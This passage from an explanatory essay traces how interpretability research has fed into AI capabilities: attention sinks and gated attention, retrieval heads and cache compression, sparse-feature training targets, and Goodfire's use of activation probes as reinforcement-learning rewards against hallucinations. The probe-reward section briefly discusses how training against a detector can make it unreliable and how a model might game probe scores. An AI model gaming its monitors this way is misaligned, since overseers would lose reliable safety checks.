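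The programmer Evan Miller proposed the version with *b* fixed at 0 in a 2023 blog post, "Attention Is Off By One". Xiao and colleagues tested it, along with an idea of their own, by training three models with 160 million parameters. The first was an ordinary transformer and the second used Miller's softmax. In the third, every training text began with the same extra token, whose numbers the model learned. Miller's version helped somewhat, but the model still relied on other tokens at the start of the text. The model with the learned token needed to keep only that starting token in its cache, and its perplexity of 18.01 was about the same as the ordinary model's with two or more starting tokens (18.05). The learned token barely changed results on seven ordinary benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues recommended including such a token in future models.

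In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models with a term of this kind in every head. Training sets *b* separately for each head. The larger model has 64 heads in each of 36 layers, so these terms account for only 2,304 of its 116.8 billion parameters. In alternate layers a head can attend to only the latest 128 tokens, so for most of a long text it can't attend to the first token. Heads in these layers especially need another way to do nothing, although OpenAI doesn't give this as its reason for adding the term.

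OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the term as "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks", citing Miller and Xiao and colleagues. MIT Han Lab overstates the credit when it claims that the card "explicitly attributes" the design to StreamingLLM. OpenAI names two similar ideas, Miller's first, and doesn't say which, if either, its engineers started from.

OpenAI also doesn't compare the models with and without the term, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it helps. The term's use in a released model is weaker evidence of a gain than adoption usually is, because the term adds almost no computation and a developer might include it for a tiny benefit.

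### Gated attention

Alibaba's Qwen team published much fuller measurements of a different change. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, left the softmax alone and put a gate after it. The head first averages the values under its attention weights, as usual. The gate then multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1, before the layer combines the outputs of all its heads:

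gated output = output × 1 / (1 + exp(−*g*))

The model computes *g* from the current token's activations, using learned parameters. In the earlier example, "the cat sat", the head's output was 21.5. With the gate, it is 20.5 if *g* is 3 and 1.0 if *g* is −3. The attention weights still sum to 1, but the head can now keep its output small without a sink.

Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants. Most of the comparison used a model trained on 400 billion tokens, with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token. They also tried simply making the model larger. MMLU in the table is a test of general knowledge, scored out of 100.

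| Change | Parameters added (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.8 |
| More attention heads | 201 | 5.953 | 58.5 |
| More experts (parts that process only some tokens) | 400 | 5.964 | 58.8 |
| Gate on queries | 201 | 5.981 | 58.7 |
| Gate on keys | 25 | 6.016 | 59.2 |
| Gate on values | 25 | 5.820 | 59.2 |
| Gate on each head's output, one per number | 201 | 5.761 | 60.8 |
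| Gate on each head's output, one per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.1 |
| Gate on the layer's combined output | 100 | 6.017 | 59.4 |

A claim about capability needs a baseline like the comparison with larger models. Adding a gate with 1.6 million parameters lowered perplexity about three times as much as adding attention heads with 201 million. The gates also added less than 2% to running time.

The gain was smaller in a different model, which had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained for much longer, on 3.5 trillion tokens. Gating lowered its perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130 and raised its MMLU score from 59.1 to 59.6. Gating also made training more stable, which may matter more to a company. In a deeper model of the same size, raising the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) made the ordinary version fail completely. The gated version trained normally and reached its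 best perplexity at that setting.

The effect on sinks was large. In the 15-billion-parameter model, the first token's average share of attention across all layers fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In one layer it fell from 83% to 4%.

Qiu and colleagues then tested whether a model without sinks handles long texts better. They continued training an ordinary model and a gated model on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended both models' context to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which rescales the model's information about token positions. The table gives scores out of 100 on RULER, a benchmark that tests how well models find and use information in long texts.

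| Model | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before stretching | 88.9 | 79.5 | – | – |
| Gated, before stretching | 90.6 | 79.8 | – | – |
| Ordinary, after stretching | 82.9 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 31.7 |
| Gated, after stretching | 88.1 | 72.9 | 66.6 | 58.8 |

The gated model led by 58.8 to 31.7 at 128,000 tokens, but the two models were almost equal at 32,000 before YaRN. Extending the context with YaRN damaged the ordinary model badly, even on lengths it had handled well, and damaged the gated model much less. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model's sinks don't adapt to the changed position information, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation. They also didn't compare the gated model with an ordinary one trained on texts of 128,000 tokens, so the gate may save a developer some expensive training without achieving anything that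 such training couldn't.

Released models soon included the gate. The conference abstract of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* states that Qwen3-Next uses the most effective variant. That model has 48 layers, and Raschka explains in *Gated Attention* that every fourth one is a gated attention layer. The others are Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a fixed-size state. Alibaba Cloud says the gate helps to stabilize training and eliminate attention sinks and massive activations.

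According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), Alibaba used the same combination from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. An early preview of Qwen4 pairs Gated DeltaNet with a new sparse form of attention, in which a small indexer selects the parts of the text to read. Rizwan and colleagues report that Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from another Chinese developer, has the gate in its 24 full-attention layers. Unlike the H3 layer, the gate has stayed in use through several generations of commercial-scale models.

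### Limits that researchers found in 2026

Companies adopted the gate before anyone had a full account of why it works. Qiu and colleagues say sinks disappear because the gates are mostly near zero and so filter out irrelevant context. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, call this explanation "largely phenomenological" because it doesn't show why a gate would suppress a sink's effects in particular instead of shrinking everything equally.

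Kim and colleagues' own account starts from a sink's effect on a layer's output. When many tokens attend to the same sink, their outputs vary together, in a pattern that follows how much attention each token gives it. The team measured such patterns in a gated model with about a billion parameters. Patterns closely aligned with the sinks kept 74% of their strength after the gate, and weakly aligned ones kept 94.5%. When the team replaced each head's gates with their average, the figures were 95.7% and 99%, so the selective effect depends on gating each number separately. This account, based on 16 short samples of text, describes the gate's effect more exactly, but it came after the gate was already in use and hasn't yet led to a better gate.

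Rizwan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the fall in first-token attention at small scale. Adding a gate to their tiny transformer reduced the first token's share of attention from 31.6% to 26.1%, much less than the difference between training runs of the same design. Their gates stayed open, with an average setting of 0.69, compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' large model. This is weak evidence against gating, because they trained for only 1,500 steps on a laptop. It shows that a head must learn to close its gate, and that a brief test on a small model could lead a designer to reject gating.

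Nobody has yet shown that the benefit extends to the longest texts. Kimi K3's developers advertise a window of a million tokens, but Rizwan and colleagues found no published measurement of sinks beyond 128,000. They proposed a test for the longer range but did not run it. A gate also has to be part of the model during training, so it doesn't help someone who already has a trained model. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 210 studies, lists finding efficient ways to adapt existing models as an unsolved problem.

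### Did the analysis of sinks lead to the gate?

Su and colleagues describe a field that first used attention sinks, then studied their causes, and since 2025 has built on those insights to remove them. Qiu and colleagues' work on gated attention followed a different order, so it is a less clear case of interpretability leading to a better architecture than this account suggests.

Qiu and colleagues began with an earlier design called Switch Heads, which uses a gate to choose which of several expert versions of a head's components to apply. They reduced it to a single expert, which left nothing to choose, but it still did substantially better than ordinary attention. The gate itself seemed to be responsible, so they tried gates in different positions. They hypothesised that gating would reduce sinks only after they had found the best position and seen that its gate values were mostly near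 zero. They then measured the first token's share of attention in several of the models they had trained.

These measurements also show that removing sinks accounts for only part of the improvement.

| Gate | Perplexity | First token's share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| On each head's output, one per number | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| On each head's output, one per head | 5.792 | 7.3% |
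| On each head's output, same gates for all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| On values | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| On each head's output, never below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% |

When all heads shared the same gates, the model kept 85% of the improvement in perplexity and still had a large sink. A gate that could never fall below 0.5 gave nearly half the improvement and left the sink almost unchanged. Qiu and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a different property of attention. A head multiplies each token's activations by one matrix to compute a value, and the layer later multiplies the head's output by another. These two steps can do no more than a single matrix could, unless there is a gate between them. This explanation is based on the layer's equations and on trials of different designs, and does not require knowing about sinks.

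The team writes that it ran the long-text tests because the gated models had no attention sinks, and those tests gave the study's most impressive result. Alibaba Cloud's comments on stability suggest that this finding may also have helped persuade the company to adopt the gate. Interpretability helped the team understand and promote a change it had found by trial and error.

An older gate does fit Su and colleagues' description. In 2023 Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues published *Quantizable Transformers*, subtitled "Removing Outliers by Helping Attention Heads Do Nothing". They wanted to store models at lower precision, so they added gates to attention in BERT and a vision transformer to remove extreme activations. Qiu and colleagues call this the work closest to their own, but they don't say it gave them the idea.

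### What the finding changed

Neural networks have used gates since at least 1997. Another group had already added one to the output of softmax attention in the Forgetting Transformer (2025) and reported significant gains. The Qwen team would therefore probably have found gated attention at about the same time even if nobody had described attention sinks, though they might have taken longer to notice its advantage on long texts.

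StreamingLLM depended on the finding much more directly, because the method consists of keeping the sinks. Even so, someone else would probably have discovered them soon, perhaps after a delay of some months. The model collapsed when the first tokens left the cache, so an engineer who plotted its errors against the length of the text would have known to examine those tokens. Bondarenko, Miller and the researchers working on vision transformers were also all studying closely related behaviour in the same year.

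OpenAI's softmax term is harder to attribute. Miller had published a very similar formula before Xiao and colleagues' paper, in response to research on extreme activations, so their paper probably made little difference. But the people behind this earlier work had also been looking inside models and asking why heads attend to useless tokens. If none of them had done so, a designer would have had little reason to add a term whose only purpose is to let a head do nothing.

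## Retrieval heads, sparse features and cheaper models

StreamingLLM saves memory by deleting most of the text from every head's cache, so the model can't answer questions about the deleted part. In 2024, researchers found that only a few attention heads seem to look up facts from far back in a text, so software could keep the whole text for those heads and delete most of it for the others. A separate project at Meta tried to reduce the training a new model needs by using a sparse autoencoder to give it more to learn from each token.

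Both are examples of uses that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* surveys. Besides skipping computations, these uses include choosing training data by tracing its effect on a model's predictions, retraining only the parts of a model that a task uses, and improving distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Most of these are potential uses. In early 2025, according to the survey, developers still generally trained and debugged their models with techniques that don't rely on understanding the models' internal workings.

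### Heads that copy from a long text

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that let a model find one fact in a long document. They took the idea partly from induction heads. They tested models with the "needle in a haystack" test, which hides a sentence in a long, unrelated text and then asks about it. One hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the top activity for a visitor to San Francisco.

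While the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if two things are true. The token that receives most of the head's attention must lie in the needle, and it must be the same token that the model is writing at that moment. Each head then gets a score:

retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model, with the needle at different depths in texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head.

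In models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified as retrieval heads, and between 45% and 73% scored zero. The same heads also scored highly in versions of the models trained further for chat or longer texts, so the extra training seems to have reused existing heads.

The team then switched off the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, and every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Switching off the same number of random heads did much less damage. Without its retrieval heads, a model still wrote fluently but made up its answer. Switching them off also lowered one model's scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1% and hurt step-by-step reasoning, which requires the model to refer back to the problem. It made little difference when the model answered from its own knowledge without writing out any steps.

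This is better causal evidence than Olsson and colleagues had for induction heads in full-scale models. The main weakness is that the score counts only word-for-word copying, so a head that helps a model paraphrase a passage could score zero.

Wu and colleagues saw a commercial use for their own finding. They suggested that software might "radically prune out" the cached keys and values of all heads except the retrieval heads, but left trying this to later research.

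### Two sizes of cache

Six months later, *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presented a method that does this. Guangxuan Xiao had led the work on StreamingLLM and was also one of Wu's co-authors. DuoAttention keeps a full cache for the heads that need it. For the others, which the team calls streaming heads, it caches only the first and latest tokens, as in StreamingLLM.

An example with invented round numbers shows how much memory this can save. Suppose a model has 100 heads, each head stores 1 kilobyte per token, and the text has 100,000 tokens. A full cache then takes 100 megabytes per head, while a cache of 400 tokens takes 0.4 megabytes per head.

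| Heads with a full cache | Full caches | Small caches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 GB | 0 | 10 GB |
| 25 | 2.5 GB | 0.03 GB | 2.53 GB |
| 5 | 0.5 GB | 0.04 GB | 0.54 GB |

The small caches use almost no memory, so the total cache size depends on how many heads need a full one. The overall saving is smaller than in the table because the computer must also hold the model's parameters in memory. If the parameters take 5 gigabytes in this invented model, keeping 25 full caches roughly halves total memory use, from 15 gigabytes to about 7.5.

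DuoAttention doesn't use Wu's retrieval score to pick the heads. It measures how much the model's output changes when a head loses the middle of the text:

1. Each head gets a gate, α, which starts at 1. The head's output becomes α × (its output with the full text) + (1 − α) × (its output with only the first and latest tokens).
2. The team hides ten random passkeys of 32 words each in a long text and has the model repeat them at the end.
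3. Training adjusts only the gates. It tries to keep the model's final activations on the passkeys close to those of the original model, while a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the gates pushes every gate towards zero.
4. Heads whose gates stay above a threshold get a full cache, and the rest get a small one.

The procedure lowers a head's gate where doing so does no harm, so streaming heads end up with low gates and the heads that the model needs for the passkeys keep high ones. It takes several hours on eight graphics processors and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

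Xiao and colleagues kept full caches for 25% of heads in Llama-2-7B and 50% in Llama-3-8B. The newer model needs a higher share because its heads share keys and values in groups, so if one head in a group needs the full text, the software has to keep it for the whole group. These were the largest improvements they measured:

| Factor of improvement | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Less memory | 2.55 | 1.67 |
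| Faster generation | 2.18 | 1.50 |
| Faster reading of the prompt | 1.73 | 1.63 |

They also fitted 3.3 million tokens on one graphics processor, 6.4 times as many as with the standard setup. Most of that gain came from storing the cached values at lower precision, since keeping full caches for half the heads can at most double capacity.

The loss in quality differed between the two models. The next table shows average scores on LongBench, a set of 21 tasks with long texts. H2O and TOVA are other ways to shrink a cache. They and StreamingLLM had the same cache budget as DuoAttention.

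| Model and cache size | Full cache | DuoAttention | H2O | TOVA | StreamingLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 50% | 40.1 | 40.2 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 32.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, 25% | 37.5 | 34.5 | 26.8 | 29.8 | 27.8 |

With half the cache, Llama-3-8B's average score did not fall. Llama-2-7B's fell by 3 points, or 8%, and some tasks had larger drops, such as summarising dialogues, where its score went from 42.1 to 33.1. Xiao and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, which is fair for Llama-3-8B but understates the loss for Llama-2-7B. DuoAttention clearly beat the other methods on both models.

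### How much the retrieval-head finding contributed

DuoAttention credits Wu and colleagues with the concept of a retrieval head but rejects their method of finding such heads. It argues that attention scores miss the effect of the values and of the rest of the network. In tests on Mistral-7B, choosing heads by attention patterns worked much worse than learning the gates. DuoAttention also kept far more heads than the roughly 5% that Wu's score picks out, so the cache shrank by a factor of about four rather than twenty.

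*RazorAttention* (2024) had used retrieval heads to shrink caches three months earlier. It gives each of the other heads a single "compensation token" that stands in for everything deleted from that head's cache. The choice of heads mattered here too, since protecting the caches of retrieval heads preserved most of the model's performance, while protecting those of random heads brought no benefit.

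The idea of treating attention heads differently predates the discovery of retrieval heads. *ChampionKV* (2026), a method for dividing a cache among heads, lists induction heads and retrieval heads among the observations behind this kind of work. It also cites a 2019 result that a model can lose many of its heads with little harm, and FastGen, a 2023 method that assigned different cache rules to different heads. On 16 LongBench tasks with Llama-3-8B, FastGen scored an average of 32.8, compared with 40.0 for DuoAttention, although FastGen used at least as much cache.

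A team could also have invented DuoAttention's gates without knowing about retrieval heads. Xiao and colleagues adapted them from a 2017 method for removing unneeded filters from image models. Given StreamingLLM, an engineer only had to think of using training to find which heads could ignore the middle of the text. Wu's finding that few heads do most of the copying gave more reason to expect this to work, and probably brought the method forward by a few months.

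Later research has built directly on the finding. *Distance-KV* (2026) adapts Wu's score and finds that how well a head retrieves information depends on how far back it is, so the method uses both head and distance to decide what to keep in the cache. *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose the heads that reasoning models need. Its developers built the method into SGLang, a system for serving language models to many users, and measured substantial speedups under realistic conditions. This shows that giving heads different caches can work in practical software, but not that any company uses the method for its customers. Outsiders would find such use hard to detect because a cache policy leaves no trace in a model's published parameters.

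*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) suggests that attention-based scores can miss some of the heads that matter when a model has to rephrase what it finds. If so, current methods, which rely on these scores, give those heads too little cache. The paper proposes scoring each head by what it contributes to the output, but leaves the effect on caches to future work.

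### Replacing the other heads altogether

Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) achieved the largest saving in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*. They turned small transformers into hybrids by keeping a few attention heads and replacing the rest with state space components. To choose which heads to keep, they disabled each one in turn and measured how much worse the model became at looking up values in an artificial list.

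A hybrid version of Llama-3.2-1B that kept 10 of the original's 512 attention heads had 95% of the original's average score on tasks that depend on retrieval, compared with 49% when it kept none. Earlier hybrids made by distillation needed to keep at least 25% of the heads to do as well. With a few heads handling retrieval, the hybrid's fixed-size state could also be eight times smaller. Together, these changes cut memory use to between a fifth and a sixth of that of comparable hybrids.

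The link to interpretability is unusually clear here. Bick and others had found in 2025 that retrieval depends on a few pairs of heads. In each pair, one head gathers a local entry such as "scallops: 50" into a single token, and the other searches those tokens for the right entry. Bick and colleagues write that the new method "operationalizes this finding", so the same researchers made both the discovery and the improvement. However, they tested the method only on models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

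Knowledge of retrieval heads can also make a model better at long texts. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, had a model answer each of many prompts twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads disabled, and then trained it to prefer the normal answers. On HELMET, a benchmark for long texts, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 46.4 to 48.7 at 128,000 tokens. But the score also rose to 47.2 when they disabled other heads, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on identifying retrieval heads. With Qwen3-8B, disabling random heads gave a slightly higher score at that length than disabling retrieval heads, 45.9 against 45.6.

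### Training a model to predict sparse features

In ordinary training, a language model's only target is the next token, which is often a word like "the" that teaches it little. Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, added a second target made from the features of a sparse autoencoder. The work came from Meta, and the method is called CoCoMix. It has four steps:

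1. **Extract.** GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, reads the training text. A sparse autoencoder that others had already trained on GPT-2 describes its activations at each token with 32 active features out of 32,768.
2. **Select.** For each feature, the software estimates how much a change in its strength would alter GPT-2's prediction of the correct next token. It keeps the four features with the highest scores.
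3. **Predict.** The new model learns to predict those four features from its own activations, as well as the next token.
4. **Mix.** The model compresses its predicted features into a single list of numbers and inserts this after the token, where the later layers can use it like an extra token.

The quantity that training minimises is

−log *p*(next token) + 0.1 × (average penalty on the four features)

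where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and the penalty is high when the model gives a selected feature a low probability. Take the text "The capital of France is". GPT-2 might have active features for France, for geography and for formal prose. The formal-prose feature has little effect on whether the next word is "Paris", so the selection step would probably drop it and keep the other two.

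Tack and colleagues trained models with 69 million, 386 million and 1.38 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the largest one reached the same perplexity as an ordinary model trained on 200 billion tokens, but with about 43 billion (21.5%) fewer tokens. They also compared CoCoMix with distillation, in which the new model imitates GPT-2's predictions. The table gives perplexities after shorter runs of 20 billion tokens.

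| Parameters | Ordinary training | Distillation | CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 25.3 | 25.2 | 24.7 |
| 386 million | 16.3 | 16.4 | 15.9 |
| 1.38 billion | 14.3 | 14.2 | 13.9 |

The gain is small but appears at every size. Features from GPT-2 helped a model 11 times as large, although GPT-2's predictions hardly helped it.

### Fewer tokens, but more computation

CoCoMix can reach the same perplexity as ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens, but it probably needs more computation to do so. It inserts an extra item after every token, so the later layers (18 of the 24 in the largest model) have twice as many items to process. Tack and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses more computation than ordinary training. A rough count from the model's published dimensions puts the increase at about two thirds per token, or about 30% overall after allowing for the smaller number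 of tokens. The extra items also make the finished model cost more to run. CoCoMix would suit a developer who is short of text, but most of the expense of training is computation.

The extra computation might explain the gain. The team tested this in one of its smaller experiments by inserting "pause tokens", learned items that carry no information about the text but let the model do more computation. CoCoMix did better than the version with pause tokens while using slightly less computation, so the content of the features seems to matter.

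Other experiments removed or replaced parts of the method, all with the 69-million-parameter model:

- Choosing features by their effect on the next token was 17.5% more efficient in its use of training text than choosing the most active ones.
- Predicting the features without inserting them gave a modest improvement. Inserting an item without training it to predict features did little.
- Adding the compressed features to the token's own activations worked, but not as well as inserting them separately.
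- Predicting GPT-2's activations directly, without a sparse autoencoder, made the model worse.

The last result is the best evidence that interpretability contributed something. Tack and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder separates meaningful features from noise. But it also replaces continuous activations with choices from a fixed list of features, and another way of turning activations into a list might have worked equally well.

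### Concepts without a sparse autoencoder

A larger model from 2026 suggests that it might. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), from Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes a released model with 8.9 billion parameters that predicts "concepts" alongside tokens. The model averages the activations of several neighbouring tokens and matches the result to the nearest entries in a set of codebooks learned during training. It then predicts the next concept and adds the prediction to the activations of later tokens. This extends a method from *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026). The method doesn't use a sparse autoencoder or require anyone to know what the codebook entries mean.

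The model reached the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on the same data, with 51.3% of the tokens. That comparison favors the new model because OLMo-3-7B has fewer parameters. In a stricter test against an ordinary design with 8.9 billion parameters, the new model came close to the same loss with 85% of the computation. The new design therefore saves computation at a much larger scale than CoCoMix reached, although part of the saving comes from new connections between layers.

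CoCoMix gives interpretability more explicit credit than any other case so far. Tack and colleagues say they were inspired by findings that sparse autoencoders isolate meaningful features, and their method requires a sparse autoencoder. But its effect on capability is slight. Nobody seems to have tested whether the gain holds at larger scale, since the experiments stop at 1.38 billion parameters and there appears to be no published replication by another team. Other researchers were already working on the general idea. The Large Concept Model (2024) predicted representations of whole sentences before CoCoMix appeared, without using sparse features. Developers would probably have lost little if nobody had invented sparse autoencoders for language models.

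### Choosing training data by its features

Sparse features can also help developers choose training examples. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies this to instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers to follow requests. A developer wants a small set of examples that covers many kinds of request. One version of the method greedily picks examples that together activate as many different features as possible. If three examples activate features {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2} and {4, 5}, the best pair is the first and the last. Another version skips examples that are too similar to those already in the set, which lets the set grow larger.

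*Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) does something similar for images. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on the output of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and uses the features to tell common visual elements from rare ones. Data selection can then cover the common elements well and still bring in unusual examples during training.

Sparse autoencoders have a clear role in these engineering methods, but how much they add is uncertain because developers have other ways to measure variety. An earlier method called #INSTAG tags each request by its intention and selects examples that add new tags. It can run out of new tags before it has chosen 5,000 examples, so a finer measure could help, but ordinary numerical representations of text can also provide one. Neither study is evidence that a company has chosen a released model's training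 data this way.

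## Internal features used as rewards in training

CoCoMix and the data-selection methods use interpretability to give a model extra training targets or better examples. Goodfire, a company that develops and sells interpretability tools, uses readings of a model's activations to score the model's behaviour, then trains the model to score higher. Goodfire set out to improve models, so the link between interpretability and capabilities is explicit. Critics mainly object that developers may need the same readings to check a model's safety, and that training a model against a detector can make the detector unreliable.

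Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, applied the idea to hallucinations, false statements that a language model makes up and presents as fact. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. Software can check answers in maths and code cheaply, but checking a biography takes a knowledgeable person or a second language model with web search, which is too slow and expensive for the number of responses that reinforcement learning needs.

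The team used a set of probes instead, because a model's activations often show that a claim is doubtful even when the model states it. Goodfire suggests several reasons for this behaviour in its web summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*. The model may be unsure whether the user wants fact or fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers, or the parts of the model that check facts may have little connection to the parts that write the answer.

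### How a probe becomes a reward

The model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. Prasad and colleagues had it answer questions from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picked out the factual claims and used web search to label each one as supported or made up. Gemini also graded examples of corrections. Four probes then learned to predict Gemini's judgments from Gemma's activations, and the team used them as follows:

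1. **Find the claims.** One probe marks each stretch of text that makes a factual claim.
2. **Flag the doubtful ones.** Another estimates the probability that Gemma made the claim up, and flags it if the estimate is above 0.7.
3. **Respond.** Gemma looks at the flagged claim again and chooses to keep it, correct it or retract it. A correction must supply the right fact, while a retraction only has to say which claim is unreliable.
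4. **Score the response.** A frozen copy of the original Gemma, which training never changes, reads the response. A probe on the copy's activations estimates the probability that the response dealt with the error. There is one probe for corrections and one for retractions.
5. **Train.** Reinforcement learning adjusts Gemma towards the responses that scored well.

In one answer, Gemma wrote that the baseball player Babe Ruth had won the World Series 12 times. After the claim was flagged, it added that he had won 7.

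The probe's score is only part of the reward. The frozen copy also grades whether the response is readable and whether it is on topic:

reward = readability × relevance × probe score

A correction with two grades of 1 and a probe score of 0.9 earns a reward of 0.9. If its relevance grade is 0.5 instead, it earns 0.45. Retractions are easier to write than corrections, so the team also pushed the model towards a mix of 60% corrections and 40% retractions to keep it from succeeding by retracting everything.

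The frozen copy is the main safeguard because the probe reads activations from a model that doesn't change, so Gemma can raise its score only by writing different text. Prasad and colleagues found that the reward probes worked about as well on the trained Gemma's activations as on the frozen copy's. That comparison used a single training run, and they acknowledge that longer training might give a different result.

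### How much of the improvement came from training

With everything switched on, the system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma on 999 questions kept out of training. If the original model makes 100 false claims, the reduction breaks down like this:

- The trained model makes 10 fewer before any probe steps in.
- Inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma writes it prevents another 35. Later claims no longer build on the error, and seeing its own corrections seems to make the model more careful.
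- Corrections and retractions resolve a net 13.
- The other 42 remain.

The original Gemma, with the same probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, already had about 31% fewer hallucinations. A developer who released the trained model without the probes would get a reduction of only 10%. Much of the 58% therefore comes from monitoring the model while it writes, which none of the critics object to. (The full system also writes 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and picks the best, but this adds only slightly to the total.)

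When corrections were inserted into the text, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were hallucinations, but the probes flagged only 56% of all hallucinations.

As a baseline for the reward, the team had the original Gemma write 256 candidate responses to each hallucination and grade them from 1 to 10. Choosing a response by probe score succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by Gemma's grades. The activations evidently contain a ranking that Gemma can't reproduce when asked for grades. A separate reward model, trained on the same labels from Gemini, would be a stronger baseline than Gemma grading itself.

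Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final results, so some of the improvement may reflect agreement with Gemini's mistakes. Prasad and colleagues checked many labels by hand to guard against this.

They also tested whether training had damaged the model's other abilities. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 69.2 | 67.2 |
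| GPQA | Hard science questions | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning | 55.4 | 55.2 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday common sense | 83.8 | 83.6 |

Goodfire summarises this as "no degradation on standard benchmarks", which slightly overstates the result. The two-point fall on MMLU is probably not chance, because the test has about 14,000 questions. The maths results are also a weak check, because the original model scored 23.3 on MATH here, while Google reports 83.8 for the same model. Other checks were reassuring. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it hadn't learned to avoid errors by saying less. Gemini rated its answers better than the original's in 50.9% of 1,000 pairs.

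The largest gain is in cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to provide rewards for the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064. Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818, a ninetieth as much. Goodfire's web summary gives a lower total of about $2,500 for 360 steps, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large either way. The labels needed to train the probes are an additional one-time expense.

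The method could advance capabilities as a side effect because its rewards take few resources to compute. Reducing hallucinations makes a model safer but also easier to sell, and the same method could reward any other quality that takes many resources to judge but is detectable in the model's activations.

### Intentional design

Goodfire presents the hallucination work as an early example of a larger plan, which its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, calls intentional design. He described the plan in a February 2026 Goodfire essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. McGrath wants them to see what a model is learning during training and steer it at each step.

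His example is a text in which someone does basic maths while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. To see both lessons separately, Goodfire takes the features of a sparse autoencoder and estimates how strongly a text pushes on each one:

push on a feature = average over tokens of *a* × (*d* · *g*)

*a* is the feature's strength at a token, and *d* is the list of numbers that represents the feature. The gradient, *g*, shows how the activations at that token would have to change to improve the model's predictions. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Suppose a text has four tokens. An arithmetic feature is active on one of them, with *a* at 2 and *d* · *g* at 0.6, so its push is 1.2 / 4, or 0.3. A pirate feature is active on all four, with *a* at 1 and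 *d* · *g* at 0.5, so its push is (4 × 0.5) / 4, or 0.5. Training on this text would therefore push the model more toward the pirate feature than toward the arithmetic feature.

A developer could then ask to keep the maths and drop the pirate speech. McGrath writes that deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work, because the model finds another way to learn what the data rewards. He says other algorithms can do it and names several published methods that inspired Goodfire's, but he doesn't describe Goodfire's method itself. In inoculation prompting, a related published method, the developer tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this case, so that the model has less to learn from the behaviour when it occurs.

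McGrath admits that the pirate example is a toy problem, which a developer could also solve by writing maths examples in plain English. His aim is a system in which a language model uses written principles to select what should be learned from every training example. He expects this to help align models with human values, let them learn from fewer examples, and give a "dramatically better return to scale", meaning more improvement for the same computing power. If he is right, intentional design would speed up capabilities considerably more than any of the earlier cases did.

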